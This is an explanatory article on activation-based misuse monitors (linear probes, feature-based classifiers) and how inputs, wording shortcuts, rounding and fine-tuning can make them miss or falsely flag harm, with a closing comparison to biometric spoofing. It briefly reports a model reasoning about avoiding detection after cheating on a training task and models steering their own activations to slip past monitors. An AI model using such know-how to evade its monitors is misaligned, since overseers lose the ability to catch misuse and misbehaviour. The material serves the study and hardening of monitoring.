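# Can attackers craft inputs that fool activation-based safety monitors?

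## What is an activation monitor, and what counts as fooling it?

An activation monitor is a detector for misuse of a language model. Its input is the numbers the model computes while processing a conversation, not the text itself, and its output is a score for how likely the conversation is to be harmful. If the score passes a set level, the operator's system can block the answer, send the conversation to a more careful check, or alert a person. Google and Anthropic have both built such monitors for their commercial models. Typical targets are requests for help with biological weapons or computer attacks.

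People who want that sort of help have a reason to look for wordings that keep the score low. Whether they can find them depends a good deal on what the score is based on.

### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, each one a round of calculation. After each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) puts the length of this list at roughly 3,000 to 8,000 numbers for fairly small current models. Llama-3.3-70B, the open model monitored in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), has 80 layers, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 80,000 activations.

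The layers also mix information between tokens, so the activation at a word reflects both the word and the text before it. For example, "culture" starts as the same list of numbers in a question about yoghurt as in one about museums, but the layers turn it into a different list in each.

Concepts a person would recognise often correspond to patterns across the whole list, but rarely to a single number in it. A fixed pattern of this kind is a direction. Rozenfeld and colleagues describe a simple way to find one, which is to average the activations for texts that show a concept, such as lying, and subtract the average for texts that show its opposite. To check a new activation for the concept, one multiplies it by the direction entry by entry and adds up the results. A high total means the activation points strongly along the direction.

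### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. The simplest kind, the linear probe, is little more than a direction with an offset. If the activation at some token is the list x₁, x₂, … xₙ, the probe computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The first line is a weighted sum plus the offset b. The second line is the sigmoid function, which maps z to a value between 0 and 1. A very negative z gives a p near 0, a z of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive z gives a p near 1. If p is above the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

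Suppose an activation had only three numbers: 3, −1 and 0.5. With weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 and an offset of −1, the sum is 2.4 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.9, which the sigmoid turns into 0.71. That score would raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. The operator has to choose the threshold, because the formula doesn't determine it.

The weights and the offset come from labelled examples. Developers collect texts marked as harmful or harmless, run the language model on each one and record the activations. An optimisation procedure then gradually adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty. The penalty is small when harmful examples get a high p and harmless ones a low p, and it grows steeply for confident mistakes. The language model itself does not change. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes at Anthropic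 this way on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half were attempts to get information about building biological weapons, and half were harmless.

The weights measure whatever separated the two sets of text, which may not be harm itself. McKenzie and colleagues ran into this problem when they had GPT-4o write their training examples. The first batch relied too heavily on particular words, so they changed how they generated the examples and removed those whose labels were given away by words like "minor" or "trivial".

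### From token scores to one score

A linear probe can score every token, but the operator has to make one decision about a whole prompt or conversation, so the monitor has to combine the scores. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that averaging them can miss dangerous content in a long input, because that content may be a tiny fraction of the text. Taking the maximum avoids this problem, but then one stray token with a high score is enough to cause a false alarm.

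A moving average is an intermediate option. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues update a running score at each token by averaging that token's score with the previous running score. The final score is the highest value the running score reaches. An invented example shows the difference. Two prompts each have 1,000 tokens, nearly all of which score 0.05. One contains a harmful passage of 20 consecutive tokens that each score 0.9. The other is harmless, but a single token happens to score 0.9.

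| Way of combining | Prompt with a harmful passage | Harmless prompt with one stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Moving average, highest value | 0.90 | 0.48 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the mean misses the harmful passage, the maximum flags both prompts, and the moving average gets both right.

Attention is the fourth common method. The probe uses a second set of learned weights to compute how much each token should count, and the final score is the weighted average. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that each token's weight depends on the activations, whereas an ordinary mean weights every token equally.

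Monitors that run while the model is still writing its answer have a further difficulty, because the labels describe whole exchanges but the monitor has to raise the alarm partway through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two exchanges that open with the same harmless text before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score towards 0.5 throughout the shared opening, although nothing bad has happened yet. The paper's training method puts most of the weight on the places where the probe's score for harm is highest, so a low score during the opening is barely penalised. The method also averages over 16 tokens at a time during training, to keep a single outlying token from flagging a whole exchange.

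No single way of combining scores works best in every test. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, attention did best overall and the plain mean did almost as well, probably because judging whether a conversation is high-stakes takes context from all of it. In Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' tests, which had a different target, the mean did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried. Even smoothed scores can depend heavily on a few loaded words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that this causes false alarms in harmless expert discussions of biology, and got better results by requiring consistent evidence from several stretches of text before the score could rise.

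Gao (2026) concludes in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that good results for a score alone do not show that a monitor works, because an operator deploys the score together with a rule for combining scores and a threshold.

### Feature-based monitors

While a trained probe reads a direction learned from labelled examples, a feature-based monitor starts from a large dictionary of directions learned without labels. The dictionary usually comes from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained on a huge number of activations to reconstruct each one as accurately as possible from only a few dictionary entries. These entries are called features, and researchers hope that each one stands for a single concept that a person could name. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) used a dictionary of about 512,000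 features for an OpenAI model, with around 64 active at any token.

The next stage uses labels. Tillman and Mossing average each feature's strength over the positive examples and over the negative ones, keep the features whose two averages differ most, and train an ordinary classifier on those. The result is still a kind of probe, but its inputs are feature strengths instead of the raw numbers that a plain probe uses.

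The main attraction of a classifier built on dictionary-learning features is that people can see which features it relies on. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues inspected their bioweapons classifier and found that some of the features it used reflected quirks of the training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) confirms that features can also reflect such quirks in detectors of malicious prompts.

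Researchers disagree about whether features also make a monitor more accurate. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared features with standard methods on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage. Tillman and Mossing found one when they took each feature's maximum over all the tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used only the last token, which might explain the disagreement, but when they also tried several tokens, standard methods did about as well as features. The strongest evidence for features comes from a company reporting on its own product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a monitor that finds personal data in messages to a Japanese firm's AI agents. The feature-based version handled the move from synthetic training data to real messages much better than plain probes did. That is one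 task, much of it in Japanese, so it is limited evidence about misuse detection in general.

Some designs fit neither description neatly. GAVEL trains detectors for small named concepts, such as making a threat, and combines them with written rules. It belongs with the probes because it learns each concept from its own set of examples. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) translates activations into readable sentences, but it has to generate hundreds of tokens per activation, which makes it far too slow to screen every token of a long conversation.

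### Why read activations at all?

Activation monitors are used mostly because they add little computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway to produce an answer, so the only extra work is the weighted sum. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which they count as having 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each. A probe on all of them needs one multiplication and one addition per number, or about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model of four billion parameters as the monitor would take about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

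Part of the saving is lost if the monitor reads a different model's activations. Goodfire's monitor runs a small second model alongside the main one and probes the smaller one.

Probes take less compute than language-model monitors but are somewhat less accurate. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Developers therefore often use a probe as the first stage of a cascade, to screen everything and pass suspicious cases to a classifier that takes more compute.

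A more ambitious argument for activation monitors, that activations reveal things the text conceals, fails in principle when the monitor's operator has the whole text. Gao explains that the model computes its activations from the text by a fixed procedure, so someone with the same model and enough computing power could recover anything in the activations from the text. In practice, a probe may still get at the information more easily. On the personal-data task, Goodfire's small model scored 51% on a combined measure of accuracy when asked directly, while a probe reading its activations scored 96%.

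In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) compared monitors trained on a model's original activations with monitors trained on activations from altered copies of the same conversation, with the wording or formatting changed. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Using the original activations improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best of the altered versions. Their tasks concerned models swayed by hints or planted instructions, so the figure may not apply to misuse.

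An attacker can try to fool an activation monitor because the model computes its activations from the input by a fixed procedure. Whoever writes the input therefore indirectly influences every activation the monitor reads.

### Concealment and false triggering

An attacker can try to cause either of two mistakes. In concealment, a harmful use scores below the threshold and passes as harmless. This helps the attacker only if the model can still give a useful answer. In false triggering, a harmless use scores above the threshold and sets off an alarm.

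The distinction is older than language models. *The Security of Machine Learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classifies attacks on learning systems, using a spam filter as its example. According to a summary in an open textbook from eCampusOntario, integrity attacks try to increase false negatives, while availability attacks try to increase false positives.

False triggering can also do damage, though concealment is the more obvious worry. Somebody could plant text in a document to make another person's assistant refuse to work on it. Enough false alarms would overwhelm reviewers or tempt the operator to raise the threshold, which would make concealment easier. In a cascade, false alarms at the first stage mostly cost money, because each one sends a harmless conversation to the expensive classifier.

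Each kind of mistake has its own rate. Suppose an operator handles 10,000 conversations in a day, of which 100 are attacks. The monitor raises an alarm on 80 of the attacks and on 99 of the 9,900 legitimate conversations.

- The missed-attack rate is the share of attacks that pass as harmless: 20 out of 100, or 20%. Machine-learning researchers call it the false negative rate, and specialists in biometrics call it APCER.
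- The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate inputs that the monitor flags: 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The corresponding names are false positive rate and BPCER.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, more than half of the day's 179 alarms are false, because legitimate conversations are much more common than attacks.

The two rates pull against each other. Raising the threshold cuts false alarms and lets more attacks through, so either rate means little without the other. A summary figure like AUROC can hide the problem completely. Gao tested a monitor on an AI agent that was reading planted instructions, and it reached an AUROC of 0.92, which looks excellent. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out the planted instruction. (Gao had wanted at least 40 such cases and treats the sample as too small.)

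The rates also depend on whether they are measured per check or per task. If a monitor gives a false alarm on 5% of checks and each harmless task involves ten independent checks, about 40% of those tasks will have at least one false alarm, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.40.

Many monitor errors don't involve an attacker. In He and colleagues' study, biologists set off the probes with ordinary conversations about their work. Those conversations count toward the false-alarm rate, but false triggering is an attack only when someone causes it on purpose.

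### Outside users and models that hide

Developers want activation monitors for two jobs, which Oldfield and colleagues describe as preventing misuse by adversaries and catching misaligned behaviour by the model itself. Monitors can fail at each job in a different way. In the misuse case, the attacker is an outside user who can change only the text going into the model, not the weights of the model or the monitor.

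In the other case, the model itself causes the monitor to fail. If training rewards a model for not triggering a monitor, its weights can change, without anyone crafting an input, until the same text no longer produces the activations the monitor was built to read. There are early signs that this concern is real. Anthropic reports that a tool that translates activations into text showed Claude Mythos Preview thinking about how to avoid detection after it had cheated on a training task. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, found that most of the models they tested can control their own activations to some extent when told to, which is sometimes enough to evade a monitor in simple tasks.

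Outside users attack a monitor by crafting inputs. Good performance against these inputs is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a model that had learned to hide from it, and vice versa.

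## Why can a monitor's score change when the harm does not?

A linear probe turns an activation of several thousand numbers into a single score. Most changes to the activation barely affect the score, but a small change in the right direction can affect it a lot. A two-dimensional example shows why.

### The geometry

Suppose a probe has weights of 3 and 4 and an offset of −20, and the monitor raises an alarm when the weighted sum plus the offset is above 0. The activation (4, 4) scores 12 + 16 − 20 = 8, which sets off the alarm.

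We can treat the activation as a point on a graph and the weights as an arrow of length √(3² + 4²) = 5. A move of length 2 directly against the arrow subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and takes the point from (4, 4) to (2.8, 2.4). The score there is 8.4 + 9.6 − 20 = −2, so the alarm does not go off. A move of length 5 at right angles to the arrow adds (4, −3) and takes the point from (4, 4) to (8, 1). The score there is 24 + 4 − 20 = 8, the same as at the start, even though this move is longer.

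The general rule is

change in score = length of the weights × length of the move × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the move and the weights. For the move against the arrow this gives 5 × 2 × (−1) = −10. At right angles the cosine is zero, so the length of the move doesn't matter. The rule also gives the shortest move that brings the score down to the threshold, which is 8 / 5 = 1.6.

Real activations can change in far more ways without changing the score. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers in each activation. A linear probe's score depends on only one direction, set by its weights, and there are 4,095 independent directions at right angles to it. On average, only 1/4,096 of a random move's squared length lies along the weights, so typically about 1/64 of its length affects the score. A random move would need a length of about 128 to shift an activation by 2 along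 the weights, while a move aimed in that direction needs a length of only 2.

A change chosen to lower the score can also be hard to notice, because it can be spread across all the activation's numbers. If every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, shifting each of the 4,096 numbers by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 4,096 × 0.05 × 0.01, or about 2. Probes with several stages of calculation have curved boundaries instead of straight ones, but they still reduce thousands of numbers to one, so their scores also stay the same under many changes.

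Whether anyone can fool a monitor in practice still depends on which activations a person can produce by typing, and on whether the model remains able to do the harmful task once its activations have changed.

### What text can reach

An outside user can't set a model's activations directly, which limits the activations they can produce. Researchers can alter activations directly through steering, which means adding a direction to them while the model runs to change its behaviour. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation. All possible prompts could be numbered in a list, and each produces particular activations, but the space of possible activations is continuous. The probability that a steered activation exactly matches one produced by a prompt is therefore zero.

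They also looked for matches in three models of roughly a billion parameters or fewer. For each steered prompt, they searched the model's entire vocabulary for tokens that would reproduce the activations, and every search failed at the first token. When they chose the nearest tokens instead, they mostly recovered the original prompt.

So silencing a probe by editing activations doesn't show that a user could silence it by typing a prompt. The result is less reassuring for someone operating a monitor, though, because an attacker doesn't need to match the edited activation exactly. In the worked example, any activation with 3x₁ + 4x₂ below 20 avoids the alarm, and that is half the plane. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

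A more serious objection is that lowering the score might also leave the model unable to do the task. Suppose a model can't plan a network break-in without representing in its activations that it is doing so. If the probe reads that representation, any wording that suppresses it should also prevent the model from planning the break-in. The attacker would get past the monitor but receive a useless answer. This would give the probe an advantage over a filter that checks only words, but only if the model itself uses the direction that the probe reads.

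### Readable directions and used directions

A probe can learn any direction that separates its training examples, whether or not the model uses that direction. An unused direction may be like a car's brake lights, which reliably show that the car is braking but can be removed without affecting the brakes. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activation along it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

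Some directions pass this test. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified one in chat models. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The models use this direction to refuse, but they don't need it to carry out a harmful request. The argument above would therefore not apply to a monitor that reads this direction, because weakening the signal makes the model more likely to help.

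Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much a probe and a model rely on the same features. They used a published truth probe and instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true or false. With a sparse autoencoder, they listed the features most closely aligned with the probe and those that most affected the model's answer. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists.

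The researchers then removed features from the model's activations. Removing features that were on both lists changed the model's answer for 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number that only the probe relied on changed 6% of answers, compared with 1% for random features. Yet removing these probe-only features changed the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones. The pattern held on fresh samples, but the gap in changed answers was smaller, at 10.5% for shared features and 5.9% for probe-only ones. The experiment covered only one model and one artificial task.

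The choice of layer also matters. In the one model that *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined, the other speaker's level of expertise was easiest to read at layer 8, but altering it there had no effect on the model's output. The same alteration past the midpoint of the network had a large effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in vision models that count objects, some parts of the final layer held a readable count that the model no longer used, and some parts of the middle layers affected the answer although probes could recover little from them.

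These experiments all changed activations inside the network, usually at a single layer. New wording changes every layer at once, so the experiments don't prove that text can lower a probe's score without disrupting the task, but they do remove the main reason to assume it can't. A probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the model needs the information the probe detects, and few developers of misuse monitors report testing whether it does.

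### What probes learn from their training data

If a probe has mostly learned the typical wording of harmful requests, its score will change with the wording. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in models of 4 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The researchers trained probes to separate public collections of malicious prompts from collections of ordinary instructions and questions. On new prompts from the same collections, the probes were right more than 98% of the time.

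The researchers then trained a much simpler classifier on n-grams, which are single words or short runs of consecutive words. It has no access to the model and only counts how often each n-gram appears in malicious and in ordinary prompts. Its accuracy ranged from 84 to 100% and was above 95% for most pairs of collections, so wording alone was nearly enough to solve the task. This doesn't show that the probes relied on wording, because almost any method will do well on two collections that are worded so differently.

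Their next experiment is better evidence. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe that had learned to recognise harm should let these prompts through. Instead, the probes flagged between 63 and 92% of them. GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts so that they no longer followed the sentence patterns of the malicious collection, and most of the false alarms went away. With prompts from a collection called AdvBench, the probes classified the following percentages correctly:

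| Model | Original test set | Harmless content, same phrasing | Harmless content, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

Single words had a similar effect. The probes gave false alarms on 40 to 80% of a set of safe questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

Probes trained on one malicious collection also caught only between 0 and 43% of the prompts in two others. The probes on Llama-3.1-70B missed more than those on the 8B version. When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether a prompt was safe, three of them were right at least 96.5% of the time. Those models could tell safe prompts from malicious ones, but the probes had failed to detect the difference.

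The classifiers that Wang and colleagues tested all learned from the same sort of data, in which malicious prompts came from one source and ordinary prompts from another, without matching their style. Phrasing was therefore an easy way to tell the two apart, and training does not discourage a probe from using it. Wang and colleagues conclude that shallow pattern-learning is inherent to probing, because other kinds of classifier failed in the same way. That conclusion is too strong, since the shared flaw in the data could explain why they all failed.

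Better-matched tests do show that probes detect more than wording. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on XSTest, a benchmark where alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts. The probes beat a text classifier in every comparison, by an average of 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC depending on the model family. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 requests with deliberately misleading surface cues to test probes that identify which capabilities a request calls for. The probes got 60 to 62% of these requests completely right, compared with 36 to 39% for text classifiers. The same probes scored 92 to 94% on ordinary requests, so the misleading cues reduced their accuracy by about a third.

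The advantage can also fade when the prompts come from a different source. *Linear Probes Transfer* tested its XSTest probes on OR-Bench, a benchmark that other people had written using a different method. At their default threshold, the probes flagged roughly a third of benign requests that only sound dangerous. With the threshold set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, they caught 19 to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, which were also harmful but tended to score lower.

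Some of the disagreement between studies probably comes from the benchmarks. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that word-count classifiers do well on several standard safety benchmarks, particularly when the same distinctive words appear in the training and test sets, and get much worse when the researchers hold those words out. A high score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show that a probe has learned anything about harm. The study by He and colleagues that found the biology false alarms discussed earlier also found that probes mistook talk of strategy in a game for harmful intent.

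### Detectors that ignore the rule

Whether something is harmful often depends on two facts together, and a detector may respond to only one of them. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) found a clear case of this in detectors that check text against written rules. In one example, a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company keeps it for 400. A detector correctly flags the case, but it also flags the case when the rule is deleted or replaced with an unrelated one.

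Their main probe was a simple difference between two averages, taken from a small set of compliant and violating cases. They tested it on cases from 20 areas of regulation, after cutting a field that stated the outcome in plain words. They then changed the rule in the text, refitted the probe each time, and measured AUROC:

| Text given to the probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scenario with the correct rule | 0.952 |
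| Scenario with no rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario with the rule shuffled | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule from another area | 0.955 |
| Rule with no scenario | 0.563 |

The rule made no useful difference. The probe had learned which scenarios sound like violations, and in this dataset that was enough.

To rule out the shortcut, Sadhu and colleagues built a benchmark of 200 sets, each with two rules and two scenarios. Each scenario breaks one rule and complies with the other, so the answer can't be determined from the rule or the scenario alone. A word-based classifier scored 0.500, which is chance. The existing probe scored 0.50 to 0.54, and the best new probe, trained on this benchmark, reached 0.670. Guard models, which are separate language models trained to classify text, scored at most 0.54, including one designed to take a custom policy as input. A language model that reasoned step by step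 before answering reached 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets, so the problem is solvable.

The audit also compared probes with plain word counts. The researchers pooled 11 datasets on compliance and safety, held each one out in turn, and trained on the rest. The probe and a word-count classifier both had a mean AUROC of 0.728, but their scores differed widely on some datasets. On the held-out regulatory cases, the probe scored 0.783 and word counts 0.523, while on questions about law, word counts scored much higher. The researchers had also set a stricter standard in advance, which the probe narrowly missed: it clearly beat the best simple baseline in 11 of the 20 regulatory areas, and the standard required at least 12.

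Even the order of the text mattered. The probe reads the activation at the last token, and its AUROC dropped from 0.952 to 0.668 when the text gave the same facts but ended with the rule instead of the case.

Most misuse monitors don't take a written rule as input, so they can't fail in exactly this way. But they have a similar problem whenever the same passage is harmful in one context and acceptable in another. A monitor that responds mainly to alarming scenarios will give the passage a high score in both contexts. Context can also make an otherwise harmless passage harmful without changing the score much.

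### Rounding errors

The same prompt can get different scores on different occasions. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on details such as the number format and how many requests the hardware processes together, so the prompt's activations can vary slightly.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) trained 768 probes on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to classify the sentiment of film reviews or to recognise spam. It then ran the probes under other number formats and batch sizes. In one common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size moved activations by around 1% of their length.

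Rounding errors hardly affected probes that read the prompt. Only 0.076% of verdicts changed, and accuracy never moved by more than half a percentage point. This is partly because rounding errors aren't chosen to exploit the probe's weights, and most examples are much further from the threshold than the errors could move them. The few verdicts that changed were for examples very close to the threshold.

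Probes that read the model's answer were less stable. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between runs. Nearly all of these changes occurred when rounding made the model choose a different word, and the rest of the answer then differed too. In those cases 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% when the text stayed the same, so the probes were mostly reacting to a real difference in what they read.

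Most of these changes did not show up in overall accuracy, because changes in one direction cancelled changes in the other. At the twentieth token, accuracy moved by only 0.3 points, although about nine times that share of verdicts had changed. Khatri also expects safety monitors to be more sensitive to rounding than these probes, because the monitors work on harder examples and use thresholds that allow few false alarms. Still, rounding seems a minor weakness compared with phrasing.

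### Monitors that go out of date

Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on new data, is a bigger problem. It changes the model's weights and can move the activations for a given text, while the probe keeps its old direction. Suppose fine-tuning rotated every activation in the worked example 45 degrees clockwise. The point (4, 4) would move to about (5.7, 0), and the old probe's score for it would fall from 8 to about −3. All the points would still be the same distance from one another, so a new probe could separate them as well as before.

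Duan (2026) reports a similar effect in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*. Duan trained linear probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and prompts that a model ought to refuse, then kept the probes fixed while the models went through 12 kinds of update. This gave 2,520 tests, one for each combination of model, probe, layer, update and training sample. Duan classed a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop.

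Only 1.9% of tests showed a big drop after quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. After fine-tuning, 43 to 54% did, depending on the method. AUROC fell below 0.70, which Duan counted as unusable, in about one in seven fine-tuning tests. The probes for personal data had big drops most often, in 57% of all their tests, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 8% for prompts the model should refuse.

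A small fall in AUROC can accompany a larger fall in detection at the thresholds operators use. Across all updates, the median fall in AUROC for the harmful-request probes was 0.024. But with the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of harmful requests the probes caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

After a model is updated, the information a probe needs usually remains in the activations. When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired the original probes without retraining them. This involved running the same unlabelled texts through the old and new versions of a model, fitting a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the original probe to the result. In a separate set of 216 tests, this method repaired all 111 of the probes that needed it.

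*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) confirms the broad pattern, finding clear losses in probe performance after fine-tuning on refusals and much smaller ones after quantization. To reduce these losses, it describes each activation by its position relative to a set of reference examples, which changes less when the whole activation space shifts. On one model, probes using these relative positions lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points on average after the updates. Both studies used fairly small open models, so it is uncertain how large the effect would be in a large commercial system. But an operator who fine-tunes a model and keeps the old probe can't assume that earlier test results still apply.

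The risk is greater when developers use the probe's score to train the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests one remedy, which is to keep refitting the probe on the model's current activations during training.

### Feature-based monitors

Much less evidence of this kind exists for feature-based monitors. The closest studies measure how stable the features are, but not how often a complete monitor's classification would change.

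Sparse autoencoder features can be unstable in a way that plain probes are not. Only the strongest few features are active at any token, so a slight change in the activation can push one below the cut-off and lift another above it. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini replace one word in a short text with a synonym. The meaning barely changed, but on average only 66 to 73% of the most active features stayed the same. However, the synonyms never switched on or off any of the individual features that the researchers had chosen to track, so whether a monitor would be affected depends on which features it uses. In the same study, changes designed to disturb the features had a much larger effect on them, but linear probes on the same activations were almost unaffected.

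Quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits, can also make its features noisier. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) compared each feature's strength in Google's Gemma-2-2B before and after rounding, token by token, and counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9. At 8 bits, 99% of features survived. At 7 bits, 81% did, even though the model had become slightly better at predicting text, and at 6 bits, 51% did. Almost all the others were noisier but still partly recognisable, and features with weak signals were damaged most. An operator who checked only the quality of the model's text would have missed the damage.

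Feature-based monitors are not necessarily less stable than plain probes. A classifier that combines many features could absorb much of this noise, and Goodfire's feature-based monitor held up better than plain probes when moved from synthetic to real messages. Nobody appears to have tested a complete feature-based misuse monitor with equivalents of Wang and colleagues' harmless rewrites or Duan's fine-tuning tests.

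## How did biometrics come to classify attacks on its detectors?

Most of the monitor errors described so far were accidental. Developers of fingerprint, face and iris recognition systems also spent years measuring accidental errors before they had a settled way to test for errors that attackers cause deliberately. They now have international standards for these tests, and much of the vocabulary also applies to activation monitors.

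### Chance matches between strangers

A fingerprint system stores a record of each user's finger, called a template. When someone claims to be that user, the system compares a new scan with the template and accepts the claim if the two are similar enough. The traditional measure of its security is the false accept rate, the share of false claims that it accepts. Testers can estimate this rate by scanning a group of volunteers and comparing each person's scan with everyone else's template. With 200 volunteers, they would make 200 × 199 = 39,800 comparisons, and four matches would mean a rate of about 1 in 10,000.

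None of these volunteers is trying to resemble anyone else. *Biometrics system security* (Adler, 2007) describes the false accept rate as a measure of how well a system resists "zero-effort" attackers.

Mansfield and Wayman (2002) limited their guide, *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, to error rates and speed, but listed vulnerability and security among the omitted subjects that were "possibly more important". They had reason to start with the basics, since laboratories had been using conflicting test methods for two decades.

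A system can have a very low false accept rate and still be easy to fool. *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* (Czajka and Bowyer, 2018) reports that the best iris-matching software can keep false matches down to 1 in 100,000 while rejecting fewer than 1% of genuine users. It also describes a 2006 experiment with two commercial iris scanners, in which one matched colour printouts to the right person's template in 15.6% of cases and the other in 86.7%. The scanners were much older than the software, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but even 15.6% is more than 10,000 times the software's false match rate.

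### Gummy fingers and signs of life

The best-known demonstration with fingerprints is *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems* (Matsumoto et al., 2002). Matsumoto and colleagues made artificial fingers from cheap gelatin, and the 11 fingerprint devices they tested accepted them at extremely high rates. Some of the fakes were copied from prints left on glass, which didn't require the finger's owner to cooperate.

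Lowering the false accept rate would not have solved this problem. A good gelatin copy has the owner's ridge pattern, so a matcher that recognises the pattern better may also recognise the copy better. The system needed a separate check on whether the object touching the sensor was a real finger. Matsumoto and colleagues found that inventors had already described such checks in patents, but manufacturers usually didn't mention whether their products included them.

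These checks became known as liveness detection. Some look for physical signs of life, such as a pulse. Others ask the user to blink, turn their head or read out a random code. *Security in biometric systems* (Serratosa, 2020) describes how a thief cut off a car owner's finger to get past the car's fingerprint lock. The finger started the car once but later stopped working because the system had protection against dead samples.

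Liveness tests turned out to be unsuited to some attacks, because a person wearing a silicone mask or with surgically altered fingertips is still alive. *Presentation Attack Detection* (Busch, 2024) gives another example, make-up applied to look like another person. The system can't reject everyone in make-up, because honest users wear it too.

Early research on detecting fakes also made the problem look easier than it was. Czajka and Bowyer say that the first papers on iris fakes often reported near-perfect accuracy on idealised versions of the task, and that more realistic tests gave lower figures. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested were also less accurate on unfamiliar collections of prompts.

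### A definition based on purpose

The international standards for this work, the ISO/IEC 30107 series, use the term "presentation attack detection" instead of "liveness". (ISO and IEC are standards bodies that publish technical standards jointly.) ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023) defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the sensor "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". This edition replaced the first, from 2017.

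Under this definition, whether something is an attack depends on the person's purpose, not the material used. A gelatin finger counts, and so does a real finger that its owner has deliberately damaged. The opposite of an attack is a bona fide presentation, in which the person uses the system as its policy intends. Clumsy or badly trained people still count as bona fide users, so a detector that rejects them is wrong.

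The standard also explains why the older accuracy tests were a poor model for the new attack tests. Accuracy tests assume that people cooperate and make mistakes only through ignorance or inexperience. Attackers look for a weakness and exploit it, so the result of an attack test depends partly on how good the tester is at finding one.

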